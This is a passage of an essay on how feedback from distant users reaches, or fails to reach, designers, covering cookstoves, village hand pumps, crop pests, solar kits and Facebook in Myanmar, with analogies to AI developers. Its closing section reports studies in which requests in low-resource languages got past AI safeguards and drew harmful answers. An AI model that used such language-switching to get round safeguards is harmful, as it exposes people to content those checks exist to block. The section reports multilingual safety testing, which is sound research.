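Hanna, Duflo and Greenstone (2016), in *Up in Smoke*, studied a stove that the charity Gram Vikas offered to villagers who cooked mostly over wood. It was made mostly of mud and had an enclosed fire, a chimney and room for two pots. It cost about $12.50, towards which the household paid 75 cents and contributed mud and labour. In laboratory tests, which Gram Vikas repeated, it burned less wood and gave off less smoke indoors than a traditional stove. To get the same results at home, a household had to repair cracks, keep the chimney clear, set the pots down properly and cover the second opening when it was not in use.

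The trial covered about 2,600 households in 44 villages. A public lottery in each village decided who got a stove first. The first third of households received theirs in 2006 and 2007, the second third about two years later and the rest at the end. Because the order was random, the researchers could compare households that had stoves with those still waiting and attribute the differences to the stoves. They followed the households for four years, measuring the carbon monoxide in people's breath (a sign of how much smoke they have recently inhaled), testing their lungs and recording illnesses, meals, repairs and fuel.

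Take-up was fairly good at first, with over 70% of the first winners building a stove within six months. But they kept their old stoves and used both. The table shows the difference between winners and the households still waiting. Households cooked about 14 meals a week in total, and the average carbon monoxide reading for cooks without the new stove was 7.1 parts per million.

| Year after construction | Extra meals a week on a clean stove in good condition | Change in carbon monoxide in cooks' breath (parts per million) |
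|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | −0.53 |
| 2 | 3.6 | −0.17 |
| 3 | 1.8 | +0.07 |
| 4 | 4.0 | +0.10 |

The first-year reduction of 7.5% is the only one of the four changes that is statistically distinguishable from zero, and only at the lenient 10% level. The researchers found no improvement in lung function, coughs, birth weight or any other health measure. Households used as much wood as before and made about 2.4 more stove repairs a year.

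Hanna and colleagues conclude that the benefit disappeared because households used the stoves irregularly, often incorrectly, and let them deteriorate. The table supports only part of this. Use fell in the third year, but it was as high in the second year as in the first, and higher still in the fourth, after Gram Vikas had returned to repair and rebuild stoves. Even then, the reduction in carbon monoxide did not come back. Incorrect use could explain that, since only about 60% of people with a stove in good condition said they used it properly. Chance could also explain it, because the fourth-year estimate is so imprecise that an improvement as large as the first year's could have gone undetected. The stoves seem to have done much less in homes than in the laboratory, but the exact reason is less certain.

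Users' opinions barely reflected this. Owners rated their satisfaction at 2.87 on average, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst), and 89% said they would recommend the stove. Their most common reasons were that it made less smoke and used less fuel. Hanna and colleagues suspect that many people were being polite to visitors they associated with the charity. They cite a similar case in Guatemala, where women said they liked an improved stove partly because it saved wood, although standard tests had found it no more efficient than an open fire.

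Politeness is probably not the whole explanation. A cook cannot feel a 7.5% change in carbon monoxide, or easily tell whether wood is lasting longer than it would have on the old stove. The feedback loop failed because users did not notice the problem and so had nothing to report. Chatbot users are in much the same position when they rate an answer they cannot check. A developer who relied on such ratings could record high satisfaction with advice that did no good.

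Some households did notice that the stove didn't suit them, but they could easily go back to the old one, just as Hirschman's groundnut traders could hire a lorry. Among the reasons households gave for not building or rebuilding a stove, lack of interest rose from 7% in the first year to about 26% in the fourth, and the share who had destroyed theirs rose from 2% to 32%. In each village, Gram Vikas also paid one person who used their stove well to encourage others and to report stoves that needed repair, and 62% of the first owners knew who this was. Even so, the share of winners with a stove in good condition dropped in the third year and recovered only during the repair campaign that came with the second round of building.

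A trial in Guatemala had produced a much larger reduction in carbon monoxide exposure, about 60% for women. Its stoves cost between $100 and $150, and trained fieldworkers inspected them every week and arranged free repairs, so households did not have to notice and report problems themselves. It is unclear how much of the difference came from the inspections, because the stove was also different. Even in this trial, the effects on health were uncertain, with no statistically significant difference in doctor-diagnosed pneumonia, the main outcome.

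The Indian results apply to one cheap stove design, and manufacturers have improved such stoves since. The researchers also didn't vary how problems were reported, so the trial shows a feedback gap but doesn't test a way to close it. It does show how much the timing of measurement matters. If Hanna and colleagues had stopped after the first year, they would have projected the reduction in smoke several years ahead. A developer that checks a correction only once, soon after making it, also risks assuming that an early improvement will last.

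### Pumps that call for their own repair

When a village hand pump breaks, everybody who comes for water notices. This makes pumps useful for studying the later steps, in which someone who can repair the pump has to hear about the breakdown and act on it.

*Ensemble machine learning and forecasting can achieve 99% uptime for rural handpumps* (Wilson, Coyle and Thomas, 2017) reports that repair usually depends on someone in the village telephoning the agency that installed the pump. This fails if nobody calls or the agency does not respond. Estimates of the share of hand pumps out of order at any one time in rural sub-Saharan Africa range from 10% to 67%, and many of the broken pumps never work again.

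Nagel, Beach and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating Cellular Instrumentation on Rural Handpumps to Improve Service Delivery*, tried to remove the need for a call. They fitted 181 pumps in Rwanda with sensors that detected pumping and water and sent the data over the mobile phone network. The pumps served about 45,000 people, and the study lasted seven months. A charity, Living Water International Rwanda, maintained the pumps in three different ways:

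- For 47 pumps, a manager in the capital watched the sensor data and sent out a dedicated team of two technicians in a pickup truck when a pump seemed to have failed.
- For 50 pumps, technicians on motorcycles made routine visits whether or not anything was wrong.
- For 84 pumps, the charity carried on as before and made repairs when villagers or officials asked for them.

All the pumps had sensors, but the charity used the data only for the first group. The researchers used the data from the other pumps to measure how long they were out of order.

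| Arrangement | Days working | Median days to first repair attempt | Median days to successful repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor data and dedicated team | 91% | 20 | 21 |
| Routine visits | 73% | 40 | 57 |
| Repair on request | 68% | 143 | 152 |

At first sight, this is strong evidence that better information helps. The wait for a successful repair was about seven times as long for pumps that depended on somebody's request as for pumps with a sensor that the charity monitored. The sensors were expensive, at about $500 each plus $115 a year for servicing, and lasted two years. But pumps with sensors worked so much more of the time that the cost per working pump was about the same under all three arrangements.

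The reviewers in The Water Institute at UNC's *Remote Monitoring of Handpump Functionality* (2018) objected that the study's groups were not comparable. Only the group with sensor data had a team dedicated to breakdowns. Repair on request relied on two part-time staff who also had to install new pumps. If the charity had given the repair-on-request group the same kind of team and a good way for villagers to text, the results might have been similar without sensors. Nagel and colleagues also chose the pumps in a way they called "semi-random", and the pumps with repair on request were in different districts from the rest.

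Comparing sensor data with routine visits avoids the last of these problems because both were used in the same two districts. The difference is still large, at 91% against 73% of days working. But the team using sensor data had a truck, while technicians on routine visits rode motorcycles, and another team had to come when a job needed tools or materials they did not have. This may be why the median time to a successful repair was 17 days longer than the median time to a first attempt for routine visits, but only one day longer for the team with the truck. The truck may therefore explain some of the apparent advantage of better information.

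The sensors also left a good deal of delay in place. Half of the successful repairs in the best group took about three weeks or more, although the data arrived by mobile phone. Wilson and colleagues, who included a member of the Rwandan team, put this down to two causes. The system treated an unusually long pause in pumping as a sign of failure, so it needed time to recognise one, and after that it took time to send a technician. (They also give the share of pumps working under repair on request as 56%, where Nagel and colleagues have 68%. The higher figure comes from a statistical model that adjusts for the age, type and depth of the pumps, which may account for the difference.)

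An Oxford University trial in Kenya helps to separate the effect of sensors from the effect of a repair service, because it included faults reported by phone. According to The Water Institute at UNC, the average pump repair took 27 days before the trial. Once a professional maintenance service was in place, repairs took just under four days when people phoned in the fault and two days when a sensor reported it. So at least 23 of the 25 days saved did not depend on sensors.

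Those 23 days do not measure the value of phoning either, since the repair service changed at the same time. Before the trial, villages had to arrange and pay for repairs themselves. SDSN TReNDS's *Handpump data improves water access* (2018) describes repairs in rural Kenya being delayed for weeks while a community struggled to collect the money. People in those villages knew the pump was broken, but they often had to persuade a neighbour who had cash to contribute. The trial also did not assign pumps at random to phones or sensors, so even the remaining two days could reflect differences between the pumps.

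A cleaner test would give the same kind of repair team to two randomly chosen groups of pumps and let only one team see the sensor data. Until someone runs such a test, the most reasonable interpretation is that a responsive repair service accounts for much of the improvement and that automatic reports add something once that service exists. How much they add probably depends on how well people report faults without them. In Kenya, people could phone a repair service that came within days, so sensors could do little to reduce delays.

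Sensors might be more useful if they could predict failures. Wilson and colleagues trained software on 14 months of data from 42 pumps in western Kenya. When set to catch 75% of the days on which a pump was broken, it wrongly flagged about 1% of the days on which it worked. The pumps were broken on 288 of 8,962 days, so the software would flag about 216 broken days and 87 good ones. Most alarms would be real, whereas the automated judge in the earlier calculation raised hundreds of false alarms for each real failure. The main reason for the difference is that the pumps were broken about 3% of the time, while the chatbot in that example failed once in 10,000 conversations, though the software is also somewhat more accurate than the imagined judge. Predicting a failure up to a week ahead was much harder. Catching 75% of coming failures meant wrongly flagging about 30% of the days with no failure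 coming.

The 99% in the paper's title comes from a simulation in which a repair service acts on these alarms. Wilson and colleagues compare it with about 70% under good scheduled maintenance. But the 42 pumps were already working on about 97% of the days observed, so their improvement would have been much smaller than a rise from 70% to 99%. The paper lists the company that made the sensors as an author affiliation.

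According to GSMA, the association of mobile phone operators, the designers of the Rwandan sensors had trouble with battery life, water leaking in and a signal that weakened inside the pump head. They eventually redesigned the sensor to sit outside the pump. A tool for reporting failures can itself fail in the conditions where people most need it, and if a sensor stops transmitting, people could wrongly assume that the village has no problems to report.

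More recent fieldwork also points to what happens after people learn that a pump has broken. MacAllister, Whaley and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting narratives and numbers*, examined 145 hand pumps in Ethiopia, Malawi and Uganda, taking each one apart, testing the borehole and talking to the people who used and managed it. Whether a pump had broken down in the past year depended mostly on physical factors such as its condition and the water level, while how long it had been out of action over the year depended mostly on social factors: demand for the water, access to spare parts and money. In some places, the outside organisations responsible for repairs were reluctant to make them because they lacked the equipment, which caused tension with the villagers. Financial arrangements and outside support that worked badly were associated with worse results than having no formal arrangement.

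These are correlations, and the breakdown figures come from villagers' memories. The researchers also chose pumps to cover the full range from good to bad, so the results do not describe an average pump. Still, they suggest that improving a product and improving its repair are largely separate tasks. A better-built pump would break less often, but the village would still need spare parts when it did.

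### Crop pests that everybody knows about

Spare parts for a pump exist, even if the village cannot get them, but for many crop pests in poor countries nobody has developed a remedy.

American seed companies have worked hardest against the corn rootworm, which does so much damage in the United States that it is nicknamed the "Billion-Dollar Bug". They have developed genetically modified maize that is toxic to it. The rootworm is not found in Kenyan maize fields, where the maize stalk borer destroys an estimated 10% of the crop each year. The modified varieties are less effective against the stalk borer. Moscona and Sastry tried to measure how much such differences matter across the world.

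They began with an international database of all known crop pests and diseases, compiled from published research, which records where each one lives and which plants it attacks. For every crop and every pair of countries, they calculated a mismatch, which is how much the pests that attack the crop differ between the two countries. Maize has a low mismatch if mostly the same pests attack it in both. The same two countries can have a high mismatch for maize and a low one for wheat.

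This makes it possible to separate the effect of pests from most other reasons why seeds do not spread. Moscona and Sastry followed individual plant varieties, through records of intellectual property protection, from the country that first introduced them to every other country that later did. In simplified form, they estimated

transfer of crop *k* from country A to country B = β × mismatch(*k*, A, B) + a term for *k* in A + a term for *k* in B + a term for A and B + error

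Suppose the crop is maize, A is the United States and B is Kenya. The term for maize in the United States accounts for how good American breeders are at maize, the term for maize in Kenya for how much maize seed Kenyan farmers buy, and the term for the two countries for distance, language and trade policy. β then measures whether crops whose pests the two countries share spread more readily between them than other crops do.

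In the most cautious version of the estimate, differences in pests reduced the transfer of varieties by 30% for the median crop and pair of countries. The effect came almost entirely from pest differences with the three countries that bred the most varieties of a crop. Pest differences with other countries had no detectable effect, presumably because those countries had fewer new varieties to transfer.

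Moscona and Sastry then looked at harvests. Production of a crop was 0.43 standard deviations lower where its pests differed by one standard deviation more from those in the leading breeding countries. To check whether unsuitable soil or climate explained this, the researchers allowed for the yields that an agronomic model predicts from geography, and the result changed little. Comparing states within India and within Brazil, which holds national policy constant, gave similar results. When the researchers repeated the calculation with each of the world's other countries in the role of leading breeder, the effects centred on zero.

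In the 2025 version of the paper, Moscona and Sastry estimate that inappropriate technology explains 15–20% of the differences between countries in agricultural productivity. They put their estimates from harvest data into a model of world agriculture and calculated what productivity would be if breeders knew as much about the pests of poor countries as about those of rich ones. They attribute the difference from actual productivity to inappropriate technology. The 2022 version, which gives 15%, describes this scenario as intentionally extreme and the findings as suggestive. The range is best read as the estimated effect of correcting the whole mismatch, and it depends on the model as well as the data.

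This is much clearer evidence about incentives than about missing feedback. The stalk borer is in the database, and the scientific literature includes an estimate of the damage it does, so a seed company in Iowa can learn that the pest exists without a complaint from a Kenyan farmer. For the pests in the data, somebody has already noticed the failure and published a report of it, and the feedback loop breaks at the correction step. Research still goes mainly to the pests of rich countries. Moscona and Sastry counted patents that mention each pest by name and found them heavily concentrated on pests present in countries that do a lot of research.

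Another possible reason for this, besides money, is that distant pests are harder to study. A breeder can read about the stalk borer in a minute, but finding out how a new variety stands up to it takes seasons in an infested field. So some of what breeders in rich countries lack is still sticky information, though complaints from farmers would not supply it. Moscona and Sastry's design does not separate the cost of this research from the lack of revenue. Both reduce the profit a company can expect from working on a distant pest, and in that sense the results are about incentives.

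Their evidence on the Green Revolution is ambiguous in the same way. In the 1960s and 1970s, an organised effort shifted some plant breeding towards tropical regions. Farmers then adopted more modern varieties, and produced more, in places whose pests resembled those around the new breeding centres. Farmers had not become better at reporting problems from a distance, but breeders were now working on different problems and working nearer to the farmers, and either change could explain the gains.

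An economist writing on Development Impact, a World Bank blog, argues that mismatch does the most harm where seed developers face little competitive pressure to consider how farmers differ. In an informal seed market, a poorly suited variety can stay in use because no better one replaces it. If that is right, a developer may neglect even farmers who could pay, as long as they have no better alternative.

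The records of plant varieties leave out many African countries, where the problem may be worst, because those countries have no intellectual property protection for plants. Moscona and Sastry checked other sources for sub-Saharan Africa, including surveys of farmers in eight countries, and found the same pattern. They also used their model to estimate the effect of more research moving to Brazil, Russia, India and China. They found that the least productive countries would gain on balance, and that the new research could partly substitute for those countries' own research.

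## Case histories, from lighting kits to Facebook in Myanmar

Case histories can show who knew about a problem, when they found out and what they did next, especially when the writer has visited both the designers and the users. Measurements across many pumps or crops can show how large a problem is, but they seldom include these details.

### Solar lighting kits from France

In the 1980s, the French sociologist Madeleine Akrich studied a solar lighting kit, made up of a panel, a battery and a fluorescent lamp, that French firms had designed for poor countries. *Comment décrire les objets techniques?* (Akrich 1987) traces the idea to AFME, a French government agency that promoted new sources of energy. Informants had told the agency that poor countries badly needed lighting, and it also wanted to help French makers of solar cells find a market.

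The kit seemed simple when its designers described it to Akrich in France, and they had a sensible reason for each feature. In Africa, she found people struggling with almost every part of it.

| Feature | Designers' reason | Effect in use |
|---|---|---|
| Direct current | Converting it to alternating current would waste much of the power | Local electricians knew only alternating current and could ruin the kit by connecting it the wrong way round |
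| Sealed battery | Poor upkeep would not shorten the kit's life | Shops outside the capital did not stock replacements |
| Non-standard plugs | People could not tamper with the connections | Users could not easily change the wiring |
| Wires of fixed length | Longer wires would lose power | The kit did not fit rooms of different sizes |
| No separate switch | A switch would be another place to tamper | The only switch was on the lamp, usually out of reach |

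The designers evidently saw users as a danger to the equipment. They wanted a kit that would work whatever anybody did to it, because their client, AFME, was going to give the kits to foreign governments.

These precautions also blocked most of the ways that news of problems could have reached France. A shopkeeper who sold the batteries or an electrician who repaired the lamps would have learned which parts failed. But local shops did not have the parts, and the contractor who installed the kits forbade users to call a local electrician, promising to visit twice a year instead. If faults occurred at random times, the contractor would see them three months later on average.

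In a later English version, a chapter in Bijker and Law's *Shaping Technology/Building Society* (1992), Akrich wrote that when people did complain, the manufacturers blamed users for misusing the kit, while users, or people who claimed to represent them, blamed the manufacturers for designing it badly. Akrich took this as a sign that the two sides had no real relationship. The manufacturers needed users mainly to justify asking the ministry of overseas development to support a product that had no market yet. She even argued that the kit did not have to do anything for this purpose, which is hard to reconcile with the trouble the designers took to make it foolproof.

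The designers lacked information about rooms, shops and electricians, and had little reason to look for it. Akrich notes that commercial considerations played no part in the design. A firm that had to sell lamps to villagers would probably have learned about the missing switch from its sales.

Her comparison with generators in Senegal suggests that designers who know little about distant users may do better to leave them room to adapt the product. Government offices there gave small generators to village youth groups, which used them for parties and rented them out. The manufacturers had designed the generators for other people in other climates, yet they suited village life quite well. People could carry a generator where they needed it, and the fuel tank made renting simple because each borrower paid for the fuel. The lighting kit's designers had made it specially for poor countries, but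 it fitted worse because they had guessed what users needed and then prevented them from changing anything.

### Heeks's model and a system that people used but that still failed

Richard Heeks, who studies computer systems in developing countries, built a general model from mismatches like these. In *Failure, Success and Improvisation of Information Systems Projects in Developing Countries*, he argued that most such systems fail partly or totally because of "design-reality gaps", the differences between what a design assumes and the conditions its users live with. The model has seven dimensions, and the lighting kit illustrates it even though the kit was not a computer system.

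| Dimension | What the kit's design assumed | What users had |
|---|---|---|
| Information | An automatic cut-off would protect the battery, so nobody needed to know its charge | Current that stopped without warning |
| Technology | Users could get special lamps and batteries | Shops that did not sell them |
| Processes | Two visits a year would be enough for repairs | Faults at any time of year |
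| Objectives and values | Protecting the equipment came first | A wish for light and television in the evening |
| Staffing and skills | Nobody local should touch the kit | Electricians trained on alternating current |
| Management systems and structures | The client was the agency that paid | No dealings with anyone who could change the design |
| Other factors, such as money | More storage would cost too much | A demand for more electricity than the kit could supply |

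Heeks singles out three kinds of project as especially risky. The first takes a strictly technical view and leaves out people, politics and culture. The other two move a system from private companies into government, or from one country to another, with too little adaptation.

He also argues that people on site can narrow a gap by improvising. Akrich saw this in French Polynesia, where solar systems had the same kind of automatic cut-off. It disconnected the user when the battery ran low, because draining the battery shortens its life. Users thought the cut-off was arbitrary and called the electrician whenever it interrupted their television. The electrician got tired of going out in the evening and fitted a fuse that let users bypass the cut-off until morning.

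The fuse improved customers' evenings, though it probably harmed the battery. It also ended the evening calls, which were the clearest sign that the design did not suit its users. A manufacturer who counted complaints might have concluded that people had got used to the cut-off. The electrician knew the real reason, but nobody had arranged for electricians to report such changes to the designers. Users elsewhere therefore did not benefit from the fix, just as they did not benefit from repairs to Jacaranda's copy of Llama.

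Heeks's model helps locate a gap but does not explain why the designers left it there. Masiero raised this objection in *The Origins of Failure* after studying a computer system in the Indian state of Kerala that people used widely but that did not solve their problem.

Poor households in Kerala need a ration card to buy subsidised rice, wheat, sugar and kerosene. They need a new one when they move, when the family changes or when the pages are full. In August 2010 about 600,000 applications were waiting. People handed in paper forms at regional offices, which sent them to one central office in the state capital that could not keep up. In September the state began letting people apply online, usually at a government-backed internet centre.

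Masiero carried out 126 interviews in 2011 and 2012 with officials, designers, beneficiaries and others. The internet centres were busy, and the online form had almost entirely replaced the paper one. Applying was quicker, but people still waited a long time for their cards because the applications still went to the same overloaded office. Its staff had received no computer training and hardly knew how to use the new software.

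In Heeks's terms, this was a gap in objectives. Users wanted the card sooner, and the system only made it easier to ask for one. Masiero considered seven possible causes: information, technology, money, organisation and politics, culture, history, and institutional habits. Lack of information seemed an unlikely cause, because the designers worked closely with the department that ran the overloaded office. Less technologically advanced states already used suitable software, and Kerala could afford it. Masiero concluded that politics had mattered most. A state election was due in 2011, and voters would see a new way to apply but not a faster back office. Kerala's long tradition of civic activism made visible services even more attractive to politicians.

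The evidence against ignorance as the cause is fairly strong, but the evidence for electoral motives is more circumstantial, since it rests on the launch date and on ruling out other causes. Masiero also found that staff in the central office were unenthusiastic about computers, but gave this less weight. It may deserve more, because changing how an office works is usually harder than putting a form online. Under either explanation, better information from applicants would not have helped much. An AI developer could make the same mistake by adding a complaint button in Kazakh without hiring anyone who can act on Kazakh complaints.

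### Facebook in Myanmar

Unlike the makers of the lighting kits, Facebook had a detailed record of what its users did, but in Myanmar that record was not enough.

In 2009 fewer than 1% of Myanmar's 50 million people had a smartphone or internet access at home. MIT Technology Review's *Facebook still can't shake hate speech in Myanmar* dates the change to around 2013, when the price of SIM cards fell sharply and mobile companies began to offer free data for Facebook. By January 2018 the country had about 20 million Facebook users, 29% more than a year earlier, according to the *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018), which Facebook commissioned from BSR, a non-profit that advises companies. There were as many Facebook users as internet users. Most phones came with Facebook installed, and shop owners often set up the accounts. Facebook had no staff or office in Myanmar.

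Some Facebook users in Myanmar spread hatred of the Rohingya, a Muslim minority in the mostly Buddhist country. As of April 2018, about 700,000 Rohingya had recently fled abroad to escape a military crackdown and ethnic violence. Few of the people reviewing posts for Facebook could read the language most of the posts were written in.

| Date | People reviewing posts from Myanmar |
|---|---|
| Before 2015 | Mostly English speakers |
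| Early 2015 | Two Burmese speakers |
| April 2018 | Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder, tells US senators that the company is hiring dozens more |
| November 2018 | 99 native speakers of Myanmar's languages |

The first two rows come from *Why Facebook is losing the war on hate speech in Myanmar*, a Reuters investigation, and the last comes from Facebook. Even with 99 reviewers, Facebook had only one for every 200,000 users.

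Software could not easily make up for the shortage, partly because most people in Myanmar used a font called Zawgyi. Computers store letters as numbers, and Zawgyi assigns some of those numbers differently from Unicode, the standard used in most of the world. The same Burmese word could therefore reach Facebook as two different strings of numbers, and software that had learned to recognise an insult in one form could miss it in the other. The research models trained on two copies of English had much the same difficulty. *An Independent Assessment of the Human Rights Impact of Facebook in Myanmar* (Warofka, 2018), Facebook's public response to the BSR study, acknowledged that the lack of a single standard made harmful posts harder to detect automatically and harder for users to report.

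Usage records can mislead in other ways. BSR found that most people in Myanmar passed on a post by copying and pasting its text instead of pressing the "share" button. Counting shares would have missed most of a rumour's spread, and deleting the original post would have left the copies in place. Many people also had two to six accounts, so the number of accounts spreading a rumour was a poor guide to the number of people.

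Even so, people told Facebook about the problem, so the company did not have to find it in its records. Human rights activists and researchers belonged to a private Facebook group with company employees, including the policy chief for Asia and the Pacific. According to Reuters, the activists used the group to point out numerous problems with the multi-step process for reporting posts. David Madden, a technology entrepreneur, said the wider warnings "couldn't have been presented to them more clearly."

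The feedback loop broke in two places. When a hateful post appeared, the loop broke at understanding. Facebook had the post on its servers and a user might have reported it, but there was probably nobody to read it. The shortage of Burmese readers seems to have persisted because the loop also broke at correction, since people who knew the country had explained the danger to staff who could pass it on. Hiring more readers would have cost little for a company that made a profit of $15.9 billion in 2017. Facebook's ignorance about individual posts was therefore partly a result of its own staffing decisions.

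Pressure seems to have mattered more than information, since Zuckerberg made his promise to the senators a month after a United Nations investigator publicly accused Facebook of serving to incite violence and hatred. But the published accounts do not show what managers believed in the years before. Only internal documents could settle whether they understood the warnings and gave them low priority, or misread them as exaggerated.

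The people most at risk also could not put pressure on Facebook by leaving, as Hirschman's dissatisfied customers do. A Rohingya family that closed its accounts would still have lived near people who read anti-Rohingya posts.

In August 2018 a UN fact-finding mission concluded that Myanmar's military and security forces had committed serious crimes under international law and that prosecutors should investigate. The use of Facebook to spread hostility towards Muslims and the Rohingya "featured prominently" in the mission's report, according to *Our human rights impact assessment of Facebook in Myanmar*, BSR's commentary on its own study. This does not show how much of the violence the posts caused, which would be very hard to measure.

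BSR consulted about 60 people in Myanmar and interviewed Facebook employees between May and September 2018. By Warofka's account, BSR concluded that before 2018 Facebook was not doing enough to prevent people from using the platform to incite violence, and the company agreed. BSR also stressed, as Facebook did, that the company could not solve the problem alone in a country with weak legal protections, ethnic conflict and millions of people new to the internet. Facebook paid for the study, but BSR kept editorial control. Opinio Juris' *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018), an article on an international law blog, called the study "anodyne" and argued that it was less of an admission of fault than news reports had suggested. BSR did not set out to judge how well Facebook carried out its own policies, which is a more serious limit for anyone trying to find which step failed.

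In 2018, Facebook hired reviewers, set up a dedicated team for Myanmar, started removing false rumours that could lead to imminent violence, and deleted the accounts of senior military officials. It also stopped offering Zawgyi to new users as an interface language and worked on software to convert text between Zawgyi and Unicode. It preserved data from accounts it had removed, and by August 2020 it had begun giving such data to UN investigators.

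It is harder to tell whether these changes worked. Warofka reports that Facebook acted on about 64,000 items of hate speech in Myanmar in the third quarter of 2018 and found 63% of them itself, up from 13% in the last quarter of 2017. Facebook had clearly become less dependent on people outside the company to point out these posts. But the percentage covers only posts that Facebook acted on, so it does not show how many the company missed.

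Suppose users publish 1,000 hateful posts, the company's software finds 400 of them, and users report another 400. The company can then say it found 50% of the posts it removed. If reporting becomes so tedious that users report only 100, the figure rises to 80%, although the software is no better and 300 more hateful posts stay up. A sounder check would have Burmese speakers search for hateful posts independently and count how many Facebook had already removed. The Reuters investigation (Stecklow, 2018) partly did this. In August 2018, during the quarter for which Facebook reported 63%, Reuters found more than 1,000 posts, comments and pornographic images attacking Muslims still on the site, including a post from December 2013.

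### The India Mark II hand pump

The designers of India's most common village pump were also slow to learn what users needed, but they kept sending people to look.

RWSN's *How three handpumps revolutionised Rural Water Supplies* (2013) describes the cast-iron hand pumps in Indian villages in the 1960s as copies of pumps that European and North American families had once used. A family might pump for half an hour a day, but an Indian village pump could be in use for ten hours a day and serve 250 people. Mechanics at Christian missions in Maharashtra noticed the difference and began to build stronger pumps from steel. The best of these came from a workshop in Sholapur in the early 1970s, but each project built its own version and the parts were not interchangeable.

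UNICEF, the UN children's agency, had been providing rigs to drill the wells. In 1974 it sent people to inspect the pumps on top of them, first in Tamil Nadu and then in Maharashtra. *India Handpump Revolution* (Mudgal, 1997) reports that about 75% of the cast-iron pumps were out of order at any one time. UNICEF learned this without any villager having to complain. It also had a strong reason to act, because a well was useless without a working pump.

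UNICEF worked with a government engineering institute and a state-owned manufacturer, Richardson & Cruddas, to turn the Sholapur pump into one that small workshops could make for less than $200. They wanted it to run for at least a year without breaking down. The manufacturer made 12 trial pumps, and in 1976 UNICEF and the state water board installed them in the Coimbatore district of Tamil Nadu. The water there was about 40 metres down and people used their pumps heavily, so a pump that lasted there would probably last in most other places.

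During the trial, the team soon found faults in the cylinder, the part deep in the well where a piston lifts the water. A non-metal cylinder designed by a consultant failed early. The team replaced it with the Sholapur cylinder, but at that depth its leather seal turned inside out and its valves failed. They then tried an older cast-iron type. When the year of testing ended in October 1977, the team had recorded only one failure among the 12 pumps. The partners tested another 1,000 in several states before starting large-scale production. By 1984 India had more than 600,000 pumps of this design, the India Mark II.

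A national standard made the pumps' parts interchangeable, and the standards body revised it three times by 1990 as reports came in from the field. One revision replaced the leather seal with a rubber one that lasted almost twice as long. Independent inspectors checked pumps at the factories, so a correction to the standard could spread to every manufacturer.

Getting news from the villages was harder. UNICEF helped train volunteer caretakers, who could send for help by ticking the type of fault on a pre-addressed postcard and mailing it. Most of the caretakers in Tamil Nadu had given up by the early 1980s, which Mudgal attributes to a lack of institutional support. Without them, the repair teams often did not hear about breakdowns.

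The designers had also concentrated on the wrong measure. RWSN explains that they wanted the pump to run for one to four years between repairs and paid much less attention to making repairs easy. To replace a worn seal, a team had to arrive by van with heavy lifting tools and pull the whole pipe out of the well. Pumps waited 40 to 50 days for repair on average. A simple formula shows why that matters:

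share of time working = time between breakdowns / (time between breakdowns + wait for repair)

According to Mudgal, a project run by the UN Development Programme (UNDP) and the World Bank found that villagers considered a pump that broke down after eight months but was fixed within a week to be more reliable than one that ran for 18 months and then waited two months for repair. They were right in the sense that the first pump works 97% of the time and the second 90%.

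From 1983 to 1988 the partners ran a second trial near Coimbatore, with about 80 pumps. They numbered each pump, and project staff visited regularly, made repairs and recorded every fault in a database. About 50 of the pumps were ordinary India Mark IIs, so the staff could compare each change with the existing design. They lengthened the piston's stroke, replaced a valve whose threaded joint came apart, and raised the water tank to stop splashing when people pumped fast. They also added a plate that made the chain under the pump's cover easier to reach, an idea from a repair mechanic on a Danish-funded project in another state. Unlike the Polynesian electrician's fuse, the mechanic's improvisation reached the designers and became part of the standard.

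The trial also produced a new model, the India Mark III, with a wider pipe that let a mechanic pull out the piston without lifting the pipe. Repairs took 67% less time. Mechanics could do 90% of them with about 7 kilograms of tools, which fitted on a bicycle, whereas the India Mark II needed a 60-kilogram kit. The pump cost 36% more, but maintenance savings would cover the extra cost in three or four years, or seven or eight if the well also had to be wider.

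Mudgal worked for UNICEF, so this account comes from inside the programme, though it is frank about the caretakers and the long waits for repair. A 1985 survey found 87% of pumps working in four districts, up from about 25% in 1974. But the surveys covered different places, and maintenance had changed as well as the pump, so the whole difference can't be attributed to the design.

With both the pumps and the lighting kits, the organisation that paid was not the one that used the product, so having a donor as the client does not by itself explain why the French kits failed. UNICEF inspected pumps after delivery, tested each change where conditions were hard, and could refuse to buy from manufacturers who fell short. Neither AFME nor the makers of its kits had arranged to hear from the people who received them.

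### Mechanism and frequency

A good case history can trace one failure step by step and show how the feedback loop broke. It can also disprove a general claim. Facebook's experience in Myanmar, for example, counts against the claim that a company with enough data will find and correct its failures.

Case histories cannot show how common such failures are, because writers choose cases that are dramatic or instructive. Suppose companies send 1,000 products to distant markets, and 100 fail because the designers never hear about problems. If scholars and journalists write about one in ten of those failures and one in 200 of the other products, they will produce ten histories of failure and four or five about the others. Someone who read them all would think that feedback gaps ruin more than two-thirds of products, when the true figure is 10%.

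Surveys are better for this purpose, but few exist. Masiero cites one from 2003, in which Heeks estimated that 35% of government computer projects in developing countries failed totally, 50% failed partly and 15% succeeded. It counts failures from every cause, including lack of money and political quarrels, so the share due to poor feedback must be smaller.

Selection can also hide failures, because someone has to notice a failure before anyone can write its history. The failures in Myanmar became known because activists, reporters and UN investigators spent years on them. If researchers had relied only on the owners of the Indian stoves, they would have recorded a success. The feedback gaps that produce the fewest complaints are therefore the least likely to become case histories. A collection of famous cases could overstate how often products fail and still miss the failures that nobody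 recognised.

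## Tests of AI models in many languages

A test can reveal a failure before any user encounters it. Tests of AI models are also quick and easy to run at a distance. The designers of the India Mark II hand pump needed a year and 12 wells in Tamil Nadu to test it, whereas an AI developer can put a thousand questions to a model in forty languages in a day. But someone has to write the questions, and a person or software has to judge the answers. Both jobs are harder in a language that nobody at the developer knows.

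### Safeguards outside English since 2023

*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) cites two of the first results from tests in many languages. In 2023 Yong, Menghini and Bach found that GPT-4's safeguards failed on under 1% of unsafe requests in English but on 79% in low-resource languages. Deng and colleagues found that models were about three times as likely to produce harmful content in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones, even when users were not trying to get round the safeguards.

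Those models are long out of date. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026) reports that asking in a low-resource language is no longer enough to get past the safeguards of several later models. In the paper's more demanding tests, however, human testers still obtained harmful answers 77% of the time, and automated testing did so 60% of the time.

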